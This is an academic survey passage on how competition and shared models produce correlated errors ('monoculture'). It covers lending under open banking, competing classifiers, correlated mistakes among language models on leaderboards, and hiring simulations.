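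Other models of competition give firms reasons to differ. *Competitive Model Selection in Algorithmic Targeting* (Iyer and Ke, 2022) studies two firms that decide whom to advertise to. Suppose 30 of 100 customers belong to a smaller group and 70 to a larger one, and each firm can reach 20 people. If both firms' models lead them to advertise only to the smaller group, about 13 people hear from both (20 × 20/30). If both firms spread their advertisements evenly across all 100 customers, only 4 do. A firm with a simpler model spreads its advertisements because the model ignores small differences between the groups. Iyer and Ke find that a monopolist chooses the most flexible model, while competition can push at least one of two firms toward a simpler, more biased one. The firms in their main model don't set prices, but Iyer and Ke note that customers who hear from both firms would get the product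 at cost, while those who hear from one would pay a monopoly price, so customers would lose from the reduced overlap.

*Algorithmic Targeting and the Precision-Recall Tradeoff* likewise finds that firms competing to target customers have an incentive to make their algorithms less correlated. Competition does not always favor simple models. In *Bias-Variance Games* (2019), firms whose total error is fixed prefer less bias, even though this makes their predictions depend more on chance variation in the data.

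### Lending and the winner's curse

Lenders have a reason to worry about what their rivals know, because a lender may lose the whole loan if it picks the wrong borrower, whereas a shop still gets paid if it sells to the wrong customer. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) examines what happens when one lender gets better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. The title refers to rules, such as those in the European Union and the United Kingdom, that let customers have their bank share their account data with other firms.

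In the model, a bank competes with a fintech, a lender that relies on newer software. Good borrowers always repay and bad ones never do. Each lender runs its own test, which every good borrower passes and some bad ones fail. The lenders then make offers without seeing each other's test results, and borrowers take the lowest interest rate.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 borrowers are good, the bank's test catches 40% of bad borrowers and the fintech's catches 35%, and no lender may charge more than 36%. (The three percentages come from an example by He and colleagues.) The fintech's test passes 65 of the 100 bad borrowers. The bank has caught 26 of these and makes them no offer, so the fintech gets them whatever rate it charges, whereas it has to compete for the good borrowers. This is the *winner's curse*, in which the lender that wins a borrower tends to be the one that overrated them.

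Now suppose all borrowers must share their bank data, and the fintech's better software lets it catch 80% of the bad ones. The bank becomes the weaker lender. Its test passes 60 bad borrowers, and the fintech catches 48 of them. The bank's winner's curse is almost twice as bad as the fintech's used to be, so the bank more often makes no offer, even to people who pass its test. The fintech is then more often the only lender making an offer, so it can charge more.

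Both lenders vary their rates at random in equilibrium, since a rival could always undercut a predictable rate. Let g be the number of good borrowers per bad one, w and s the shares of bad borrowers that the weaker and stronger lender catch, and R the highest rate allowed. The lowest rate either lender offers is

r = (1 − w)/g,

at which the weaker lender would just break even if it won everyone who passed its test. The chance that the weaker lender makes no offer to somebody who passes is

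q = s / [gR/(1 − w) − 1 + s],

and good borrowers pay r + (R − r)q on average. Before data sharing, r is 7.2%, q is 9.1%, and the average rate is 9.8%. Afterwards, r falls to 6.7% but q rises to 15.4%, and the average rate is 11.2%. Bad borrowers also lose, because their chance of getting a loan falls from 84% to 61%.

### When borrowers can refuse to share

Zhiguo He and colleagues show that borrowers may not be able to protect themselves by keeping their data private. Borrowers who are likely to repay have less to fear from a more accurate credit test, so they are more willing to share their data, and lenders treat a refusal to share as a sign of higher risk.

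Suppose 2.5% of borrowers never share their data because they care about privacy, while the rest decide in their own interest. Solving He and colleagues' equations for this case gives an equilibrium in which all the other good borrowers and about 90% of the other bad ones share. The people who don't share are now a much riskier group, with fewer than two good borrowers for each bad one.

| | Before sharing | Compulsory sharing | Voluntary sharing |
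|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for good borrowers | 9.8% | 11.2% | 10.1% if they share, 36.0% if not |
| Bad borrowers' chance of a loan | 84% | 61% | 61% |
| Lenders' total profit per $1,000 requested | $5 | $40 | $36 |

Each good borrower who shares makes the right choice, since refusing would mean paying 36%. But they would all pay less if nobody could share. In another equilibrium, nobody shares because lenders would suspect anyone who did, but He and colleagues set this case aside as uninteresting.

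The harm to good borrowers who share is only 0.3 percentage points in this example, and it depends on several conditions. Voluntary sharing can hurt all borrowers only if compulsory sharing would too. Here, compulsory sharing hurts good borrowers only if it lets the fintech catch more than about 54% of bad ones. If the fintech caught 45%, the average rate would fall to 9.4%.

If the proportion of borrowers who refuse on principle to share their data rose above about 3%, refusing would look less suspicious, and more bad borrowers would refuse too. Those who still shared would then be safer to lend to, and the good borrowers among them would pay less than before open banking, though the privacy-minded borrowers would still pay more.

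A second fintech with similar abilities would prevent the harm to all borrowers, because the two would compete. Harm becomes more likely if some borrowers strongly prefer fintech loans.

Most of the lenders' extra profit in the example comes from making fewer loans to people who won't repay. He and colleagues point out that cutting these loans raises total welfare if they cost lenders more than they benefit borrowers, so lending can become more efficient while every borrower is worse off.

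Rhodes and Zhou find that customers can do worse when only some firms have data than when all or none do, which is an argument for making firms share it. In a model by He and colleagues, sharing can instead give the rival a larger advantage than the first firm had. The gap in accuracy between the lenders matters more to good borrowers than how well the best lender predicts. If the weaker lender in the example caught 75% of bad borrowers and the stronger one 80%, the gap would be as small as it was at the start, and good borrowers would pay an average of only 4.9%.

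## Experiments with trained classifiers

In the theory of competing providers, each provider can choose its answer for one kind of user without changing its answer for any other. But when a firm adjusts a trained classifier to win one group of users, its answers to many other people change too. Several groups of researchers have therefore trained classifiers on real datasets and had them compete for simulated users, to see whether better models can still leave users worse off.

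### Five image networks

Jagadeesan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as airplanes and frogs. Each of 50,000 pictures stood for a user who wanted to know its category. The providers saw only the picture's features, a list of 512 to 4,096 numbers that an existing image-recognition network computes from it. In each simulated market, all providers had features from the same network, which was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet34 or ResNet50. The providers could fit only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

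Each simulation had three to eight providers, which started with random weights. The providers took turns adjusting their weights in small steps to increase their own market share, given what their rivals were doing, until a full round changed no provider's share by more than 0.001. A simulated user was about 22,000 times as likely to pick a provider that was certain to be right as one that was certain to be wrong.

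Providers had to name the category in one version of the task, and only had to distinguish cats, deer, dogs and frogs from everything else in the other. The table gives the comparisons that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. The Bayes risk here is the error rate of the best single linear classifier.

| Task | Providers | Features with lower Bayes risk | Features with lower social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
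| Two groups | 3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
| Two groups | 3 or 4 | ResNet50 | ResNet50 |
| Two groups | 5 or 8 | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
| Ten categories | 3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
| Ten categories | 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8 | VGG16 | ResNet18 |

With three providers and ten categories, the ranking of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 by social loss is the exact reverse of their ranking by Bayes risk. In the two-group task, ResNet50's better features help users when there are three or four providers but hurt them when there are five or eight.

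The experiments have several limitations. The networks date from 2012 to 2016 and differ in design as well as quality, so the comparison doesn't show what happens as one kind of model grows. The providers also trained on the same 50,000 pictures that served as users. A classifier with 4,096 numbers per picture can fit the details of those pictures more closely than one with 512, so some of the difference in Bayes risk between VGG16 and ResNet18 might disappear on new pictures. The equilibria are approximate because small adjustments may miss a much better classifier that is very different from the current one. Each result for five or more providers is an average of only eight runs.

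### Accuracy and exclusive users

Einav and Rosenfeld give a simple account of why a firm would accept lower accuracy. With two firms, a firm gets half of the users for whom both are right and all of those for whom only it is right, while users whom both fail leave. Its accuracy counts both groups once, so

market share = ½ × (accuracy + share of users for whom only this firm is right).

Suppose that, of 100 users, two classifiers are both right for 60, only the first is right for 20, and only the second is right for 8. Their accuracies are 80% and 68%. A firm using the second classifier against a rival using the first gets 38 users, half of the 60 and all of the 8. It would get 40 if it used the same classifier as its rival, so it switches. Switching raises its accuracy by 12 points but reduces the number of users who can find a right answer from 88 to 80.

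If the second classifier were the only one right for 12 users instead of 8, its firm would get 42 and would not switch. In general, two firms choosing between two classifiers pick different ones if the gap in accuracy is at most a third of the share of users for whom exactly one classifier is right. This means that neither classifier can be the only one right for more than twice as many users as the other. The gap is 12 points in the first case, where a third of that share is 9.3, and 8 points in the second, where it is 10.7.

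A firm can find a good response to its rivals with ordinary training methods if it weights each training case by 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of rivals that get that case right. For example, a case that no rival gets right keeps its full weight, while one that three rivals get right gets a weight of one quarter.

Einav and Rosenfeld ran experiments on three American datasets. Two contain records of arrested people, and the classifiers predict whether police will arrest them again, either for any crime or for a violent one. The third, Adult, contains census data, and the classifiers predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two to six firms trained either linear classifiers or one of two kinds of model built from decision trees.

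In one market with three firms, the firm that moved first ended up with the largest share, 36%, although its classifier was right less than half the time. For 28.5% of people, it was the only firm whose classifier was right. The other two firms had much more accurate classifiers but shared nearly all their users.

### How much competition helped

Most of Einav and Rosenfeld's findings favor competition. All firms began with the single most accurate classifier they could train, so at first anyone it misclassified had no better firm to choose. The firms then responded to one another for two rounds. With linear classifiers, the share of people whom at least one firm classified correctly rose by 28% with two firms and 50% with six in the general arrest data. It rose by 52% to 64% in the violent-crime data and by 17% to 23% in the Adult data. Every firm's market share also increased.

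Part of this can be proved for two firms that start with the same classifier. Either firm can always go back to that classifier and get at least as many users as it had at the start, so in equilibrium neither has fewer users than it started with. The number of people served is the sum of the firms' shares, so it can't have fallen either.

The improvement was also fast. In the general arrest data, two firms with linear classifiers together served 85% of people by the second round. Three firms served 95% by the end of the first round, and five served everybody before every firm had taken a turn.

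The gains were much smaller when the firms' first classifiers were already good. With one type of tree-based model, the increase on Adult was only 1.6% for two firms and 3.5% for six. In the general arrest data, tree-based models stopped short of serving everyone, whereas linear classifiers served everyone early on. Einav and Rosenfeld conclude that users are often better off when providers have less flexible models.

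Poorer information could have the same effect. Before two firms competed over the general arrest data, they served more people if they had more features. After they competed, the order reversed, and they served everyone if they had only two features but 84% if they had all 21. The trend was similar but weaker with three or four firms.

The result for two features shows how much the measure depends on users' judgment. Two yes-or-no features divide people into at most four types, and each type almost certainly includes some people whom police arrested again and some whom they didn't. Two firms can therefore serve everyone only if they make opposite predictions for every type. Such a market gets a perfect score, but a user who couldn't tell which firm was right would learn nothing from it.

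A firm may also fail to gain when it is the only one to improve its data. In one of Einav and Rosenfeld's two-firm markets, the firm that moved first gained about 12% in market share by having 15 features to its rival's three. But a firm that moved second with 21 features to its rival's nine lost about 12% compared with having the same nine. With three or four firms, the pattern tended to reverse, and extra data helped the firm that moved second.

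Einav and Rosenfeld recommend that governments encourage or require firms to make their models public. To find the people its rivals misclassify, a firm needs to know only how many rivals are right in each case. They also warn that real firms may prefer secrecy, collude, or make it hard for customers to leave.

### Firms that buy data

In these experiments, firms deliberately trained their classifiers to win market share. *Competition over data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022) had already reported a similar effect among firms that simply learn from the customers they get.

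Kwon and colleagues simulated a market of 18 firms, each starting with between 50 and 200 labeled examples. Ten thousand users arrive one at a time. A firm that is unsure about a user can offer a discount in return for the user's data. A user who is offered a discount takes one, even if another firm's prediction is better. If no firm offers one, the user tends to choose a firm whose prediction is right. Only the chosen firm learns the correct answer. They varied how many users' data each firm could buy, from none to 400, and ran the simulation on seven datasets.

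Buying data raised the firms' average accuracy on all seven datasets. On a dataset of hand postures, it rose from 40.5% with no purchases to 46.4% with 400. But in most settings, users got less accurate predictions from the firms they chose. On a dataset about insurance customers, the accuracy of these predictions fell from 87.5% to 86.7% when firms could buy data from 200 users, and to 81.4% when they could buy from 400. The share of users who got a wrong prediction rose by about half, from 12.5% to 18.6%.

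Without purchases, each firm learned mainly from people who already liked its predictions, so it specialized. On the Adult data, two of the 18 firms became so good at recognising one income group that they did worse than the other firms on the second group. When firms could buy data about people they were unsure of, they all learned much the same things. A measure of how much their predictions varied fell by about half on Adult, from 0.371 to 0.187.

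In the setting where users chose most carefully, a user was about 55 times as likely to pick a given correct firm as a given incorrect one. Suppose nine of the 18 firms are correct for each user. The average firm is then correct 50% of the time, but users get a correct prediction 98% of the time. If all the firms instead make the same predictions and are correct for 60% of users, the average firm's accuracy rises by ten points, but the share of users who get a correct prediction falls from 98% to 60%.

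The effect persisted when firms differed in budget or in how readily they bought data, and when the number of firms changed. It depended on users choosing well. If they picked firms at random, their results necessarily improved with the firms' average accuracy. On two of the image datasets, users who were only slightly selective gained a little from the purchases, while highly selective users lost. The measure leaves out the discounts, so it doesn't show whether users lost overall.

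*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes an "overspecialization trap", in which a firm can't learn to serve the people it serves badly because it never sees them. If at least half of users' choices follow a fixed loyalty to one firm, a firm's model can become arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a good model for everyone exists. As a remedy, Narang and colleagues let firms train on their rivals' predictions. In experiments with film ratings, census data and product reviews, this closed the accuracy gap between the firms whose models had been stuck at poor accuracy and the rest.

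The two papers seem to disagree about whether specialization is bad because they measure different things. In the case Narang and colleagues construct for their proof, the firm with the bad model predicts perfectly for its own customers. Its low accuracy for other people matters to those who might want to switch to it, and to the firm itself if it hopes to grow. Training on rivals' predictions could make the firms more alike, which is what hurt users in the market Kwon and colleagues studied.

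### Shared training data

Firms can also make the same mistakes because they build their models from the same materials. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiments on this in *Picking on the Same Person*. They divided the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the failures were independent, so a result above 1 means the errors are correlated.

The researchers trained one set of models on the same sample of people and another set on separate samples from the same population. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models trained on the same sample generally made errors on the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. This overlap in errors was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing average results by race could miss it.

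Sharing a *foundation model*, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Bommasani and colleagues expected models built on the image model CLIP to fail the same people more often than models trained from scratch, but they did so less often, perhaps because the models trained from scratch had all picked up peculiarities of one small dataset. Among the CLIP-based models, those made by fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's fixed features shared more failures than those made by retraining the whole network. Jagadeesan and colleagues' simulated providers all fitted linear classifiers to fixed features, so firms that retrain more of a shared model may differ more from one another than the simulations suggest.

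However, each model in a set predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance, so the models weren't competitors. The experiments show that shared data can concentrate failures on certain people, but not what those people would do if they could choose between firms.

### Generative models

To repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment with language models, researchers would train several models to compete for users, then improve the base model they share and count how many users still get a good answer. Three recent papers come close to doing this.

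Wei and colleagues let simulated platforms choose among five versions of an image generator, each adapted to certain CIFAR-10 categories. Adding a version that closely resembled the leading one made the platforms converge, while adding more distinctive versions increased variety. The researchers also ran a small test with four open language models, using published scores for coding, mathematics and following instructions. When five kinds of user were equally common, all three platforms chose Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. By the paper's scores, that model is the best of the four for every kind of user, so no user is worse off when the platforms converge on it. A new model can do harm in this way only if it is worse for some users than a model it displaces.

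Wei and colleagues also report that two of the three platforms choose a different model, Nxcode, when half of users care only about coding. This doesn't follow from the printed scores, which imply that a platform offering Nxcode against the Qwen model would attract no users.

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied real language models using data from LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Developers improved most in categories where they were behind, and more of them came close to the best overall performance. Yet developers kept their particular strengths, and usage spread across more of them. This is some evidence against the idea that competition makes language models interchangeable. But a category such as coding covers many different requests, and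 models with different strengths may still fail on the same requests.

In the third paper, more accurate answers do leave users worse off, but for another reason. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) study providers that charge for the computation a model uses while answering. In their example, a provider can spend $0.25 to be right 70% of the time or $1 to be right 90% of the time, and it adds a 25% margin to either cost. A user who values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02 gains about $1.09 from the cheaper answer after paying for it, and $0.55 from the more accurate one. The provider earns $0.06 from the first and $0.25 from the second. Its only rival is so expensive that the user stays either way, so the provider gives the more accurate answer.

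Artola Velasco and colleagues then simulated such markets using the measured accuracy of models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families on mathematics, science and open-ended questions. The market lost up to 19% of the achievable combined welfare of users and providers. The loss comes from unnecessary computation and would occur even if no two models ever made the same mistake.

### Real mistakes, simulated users

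In these experiments, the datasets determine which cases a classifier gets wrong and how those mistakes change when it improves, which the theory had to assume. The experiments with CIFAR-10, the arrest records and the insurance data all show that better predictors can serve users worse even when firms can't tailor each answer separately, so the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of the theory's simple examples.

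The researchers decided everything else, including how well users choose, what firms try to maximise and how they respond to each other. The people in the arrest records, for example, did not choose a firm to predict whether they would be arrested again. Firms do not compete on price in any of the classifier experiments, apart from the fixed discounts in Kwon and colleagues' market. To find the effect in a real market, researchers would need to know which providers people tried and whether they got what they needed, both before and after the providers' models improved. They would also have to separate the effect of better models from the effects of changes in price, advertising and the number of providers, which often happen at the same time.

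## Measurements of whether language models make the same mistakes

More accurate language models could leave users worse off if they also made more of the same mistakes. Researchers have therefore compared many models' answers to the same questions. They find that the models' errors often coincide, but disagree about whether this happens because the models are similar or because the questions are difficult.

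### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. From the one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it took 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. From Stanford's HELM, it took 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 questions with four options.

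Agreement between two models was measured as how often they chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. This leaves out the cases where they agree because both are right. Models that picked among the wrong options at random would agree 33% of the time on HELM and 13% on Hugging Face. The actual averages were 60% and 42%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. Models also made similar errors when rating résumés, in an experiment the next section describes.

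Some of the agreement clearly comes from models being related. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which adds vision to a related text model, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so more than 99.8% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

They then ran a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to the pair's agreement when the other features stay the same. The last row of the table combines three of the regression's coefficients.

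| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two average models from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On both the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards, more accurate pairs of models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more than a shared company on HELM, but slightly less on Hugging Face.

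The regression compares different models and doesn't follow any one model as its developer improves it. Its tiny standard errors also understate the uncertainty, because the 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face come from only 349 models and so aren't independent.

For users, it matters more whether two models are both wrong than whether they give the same wrong answer. Two different wrong answers are no more useful than two identical ones, except that the disagreement is a warning. These measures can give very different results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. A user who could recognise the right answer would therefore lose little from the models' similarity, but one who followed the majority would be right 84.3% of the time,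 less often than with the best single model (90.5%).

### How hard questions make models look alike

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that findings like these depend on how much agreement one expects from unconnected models. Nikhil Garg is also an author of the leaderboard study.

Suppose two unconnected models answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each model has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 30% chance on a hard one, so its overall accuracy is 60%. Someone who knew only this figure would expect both models to be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 questions, which is lower than the true average.

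| | 50 easy questions | 50 hard questions | All 100 | Expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 | 16 |
| Only one right | 9 | 21 | 30 | 48 |

The models agree on 70 questions instead of 52, and their errors have a correlation of 0.375. The only thing they have in common is that the same questions are hard for both.

This correlation can also rise as the models improve. If both models learn to answer every easy question and 40% of the hard ones, the correlation rises to 0.43, because all their remaining mistakes are on hard questions. But the number of questions that both get wrong falls from 25 to 18, so a user who can choose between them is better off.

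Jo and colleagues add difficulty to the baseline with *item response theory*, a method from psychology for analysing exams. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how strongly success on that question depends on ability. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the example, both models could have θ = 0. A d of 1.28 then gives the 90% chance on easy questions, and a d of −0.52 gives the 30% chance on hard ones.

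Jo and colleagues estimate these numbers from the data, then subtract each predicted chance from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly gets 0.7 if it succeeds and −0.3 if it fails. If two models tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same questions, these differences are correlated, and the models are more alike than the baseline predicts.

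One analysis covered 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. With a baseline that ignored difficulty, the models' results were strongly correlated, much as in earlier research. When the baseline included difficulty, most of this correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Because Kim and colleagues had measured agreement on particular wrong options, Jo and colleagues gave every answer option its own difficulty in this test. A wrong option counts as difficult if many models fail to reject it. This is reasonable for an option that would mislead anyone with partial knowledge, but it also covers an option that misleads the models because they all learned the same false statement from the same web pages. The baseline would attribute those errors to difficulty, although most people would call them a shared mistake.

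### How similar models can look independent

The paper's second experiment shows a related problem. Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so the result depends on which models they include. Suppose the only two models are exact copies of each other. The method can label every question they get right as extremely easy and every question they get wrong as extremely hard. These labels predict the answers perfectly, so no correlation is left over and the copies look independent. Adding a different model that gets some of the "easy" questions wrong and some of the "hard" ones right makes the labels fit less well.

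The same thing happened with real models. The OpenAI models on HELM seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but began to look alike as models from other companies were added. The researchers repeated the test with 40 *random forests* (models that each combine many decision trees) that predicted people's incomes from census data. The forests seemed independent until the researchers added other kinds of model.

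Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can exactly reproduce any pattern of right and wrong answers, and so explain any amount of agreement, while treating the models as independent on each question. With two models, every question belongs to one of four types: both models get it right, both get it wrong, only the first gets it right, or only the second does. The baseline gives each model a 100% or 0% chance of success depending on the question's type, which leaves no correlation unexplained. With m models, 2ᵐ types are always enough.

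Less extreme baselines have a similar effect. A baseline that gives each model several kinds of ability instead of one explains more of the agreement. As Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities to 64, the remaining correlations shrank toward zero on both leaderboards.

A claim that language models form a monoculture means little unless the baseline, models and questions are specified. Some baselines are better than others. One that gives every pattern of answers its own type only restates the data and can't predict which models will fail the next question. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons, checking whether several reasonable ones give the same result, and investigating any disagreement.

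Jo and colleagues could not determine whether monoculture exists among the models on HELM. A single ability closely related to overall accuracy described those models well, which could mean that they are independent or that they are too alike for the data to show what they share. On Hugging Face, a baseline with two abilities split the models into two groups. These groups corresponded to developers and model families rather than strengths in particular subjects, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there.

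### Measuring difficulty in other ways

One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models under study. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority's label as correct and the amount of disagreement among the labelers as the difficulty.

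The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which breaks any other link between the models. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so what people find hard explains little of the similarity. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one if they had been independent. By a standard formula, n votes with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as

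n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For these nine models, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

This result seems to contradict the first experiment of Jo and colleagues, but the two use different baselines. If an item is hard for every model but easy for people, Kohli's baseline counts it as similarity between models, while a baseline estimated from the models' answers counts it as difficulty. The models also shared a specific error, overusing the label "contradiction", which accounted for about half of the mistakes on the items that all nine got wrong.

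*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes a rougher comparison between models and people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. But the human range comes from earlier research, and part of any such correlation arises because all forecasters do badly when something unlikely happens.

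Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models and used weaker ones to measure how difficult each question was. The models picked the better of two responses in comparisons from the RewardBench dataset. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five weaker open models. The errors of frontier models from different companies were about as similar as those of different Gemini models.

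Adjusting for how hard each comparison was for the open models left the average correlation between frontier models' errors at about 0.47. But the adjustment could hardly have made much difference, because the open models' errors were a poor predictor of the frontier models' errors, with a correlation of only 0.07.

Wrong labels in the answer key can also make accurate models appear to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models independently misjudge 5% of comparisons, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Each model then appears to be wrong 7.7% of the time, about as often as the frontier models, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among the open models, but those models were wrong about a third of the time, so a few wrong labels made up a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

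Incorrect reference answers are not always the main reason models appear to make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. With the influence of extreme values limited, the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

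### What matters to users

If every available model fails someone, that person is just as badly off whether the cause is a hard question or a shared flaw. To see whether better models help users, one can therefore look directly at how often they are wrong together, without settling on a baseline for similarity. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ:

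chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example with 100 questions, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.375 × 0.24 = 0.25, as in the table. The next table applies it to the averages that Hossain and colleagues report. PKU-SafeRLHF is a second set of comparisons, about the safety of responses.

| Comparisons | Models | Accuracy | Error correlation | Chance that two models are both wrong |
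|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 16% |
| RewardBench | GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Five open models | 65% | 0.29 | 19% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT, Claude and Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 21% |

On RewardBench, the frontier models' errors are far more alike, but two of them are both wrong much less often. This had to happen because two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. If an improvement lowers the better model's error rate below the rate at which both models used to be wrong, a user who can recognise the right answer benefits, however similar the models' errors become.

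On PKU-SafeRLHF, the frontier models are six points more accurate than the open ones, yet two frontier models are two points more likely to be wrong together than two open ones. In the theory of competing providers, this pattern can leave users worse off. However, a two-point difference is too small to be reliable with only 300 comparisons, and the two groups are different models rather than earlier and later versions of the same ones.

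How to prevent joint failures depends on their cause. If a question lacks the information needed to answer it, another model trained on different data is unlikely to do better, and the user needs a model with more information. If all the models learned the same falsehood, different training data might help. If the answer key is wrong, the models may need no correction. The debate about baselines is therefore mainly about how much users would gain from more variety among models, rather than how many users the current models fail.

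Choosing models from different families may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgments, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A user may do better with a more accurate second model than with one from another family.

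When users have more than two models to choose from, the correlations between pairs of models' errors no longer determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions, each model gets two wrong, and each pair of models shares exactly one failure. All three may fail on the same question, with each also failing alone on a different one of the other three. Or each pair may fail together on a different question, so that all three never fail on the same one. The correlations are the same in both cases.

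*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the number of joint failures is small, but evaluators should count joint failures directly rather than infer them from pairwise correlations.

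*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) found that joint failure is rarer in the kinds of prediction that employers or lenders might make about people. The study tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions, so firms that use the same model may still differ somewhat in whom they reject.

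## Experiments with language models as employers and competitors

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated markets where they choose between job applicants, compete by giving original answers or pick suppliers. In these markets, the effect of using similar models depends on how many jobs or customers there are and on what firms do when they all want the same thing.

### Applicants whom every model rejects

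In the second part of their study, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The résumés and jobs came from three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. Measured against their ratings, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was higher between more accurate models. Some of the correlation may come from the researchers' ratings, because an odd rating by a researcher looks like an error by every model.

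The researchers then simulated markets in which every firm has the same vacancy and interviews the quarter of applicants whom its model rates highest. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75% would get none.

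These figures measure how much the models agree, whether or not they agree for good reasons. Twenty perfect models would also interview the same 15 people and none of the other 45. Since the applicants came from three fields, two thirds of them were in the wrong field for any given job.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared each of ten open models before and after *post-training*, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In each test, a model saw a vacancy and two invented candidates and chose one to interview. The researchers created the candidates from labor-market data on 76 occupations. They wrote eight versions of one candidate in each pair, using names that suggest race and gender and a graduation year that suggests age. Each model judged each version 20 times, with the two candidates in either order. Together, the ten models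 made 121,600 decisions before post-training and as many after it.

Let p be the share of the 20 trials in which a model chose the candidate. Bone and colleagues count the candidate as systemically excluded if

p < 0.5 for at least 9 of the 10 models.

By this measure, post-training raised systemic exclusion from 5.6% to 17.3%. For comparison, if each model had a firm preference in every test, independent of the other models' preferences, about 1% of candidates (11 in 1,024) would be excluded. If all ten models always agreed, half would be excluded, because one of the two candidates in each test loses.

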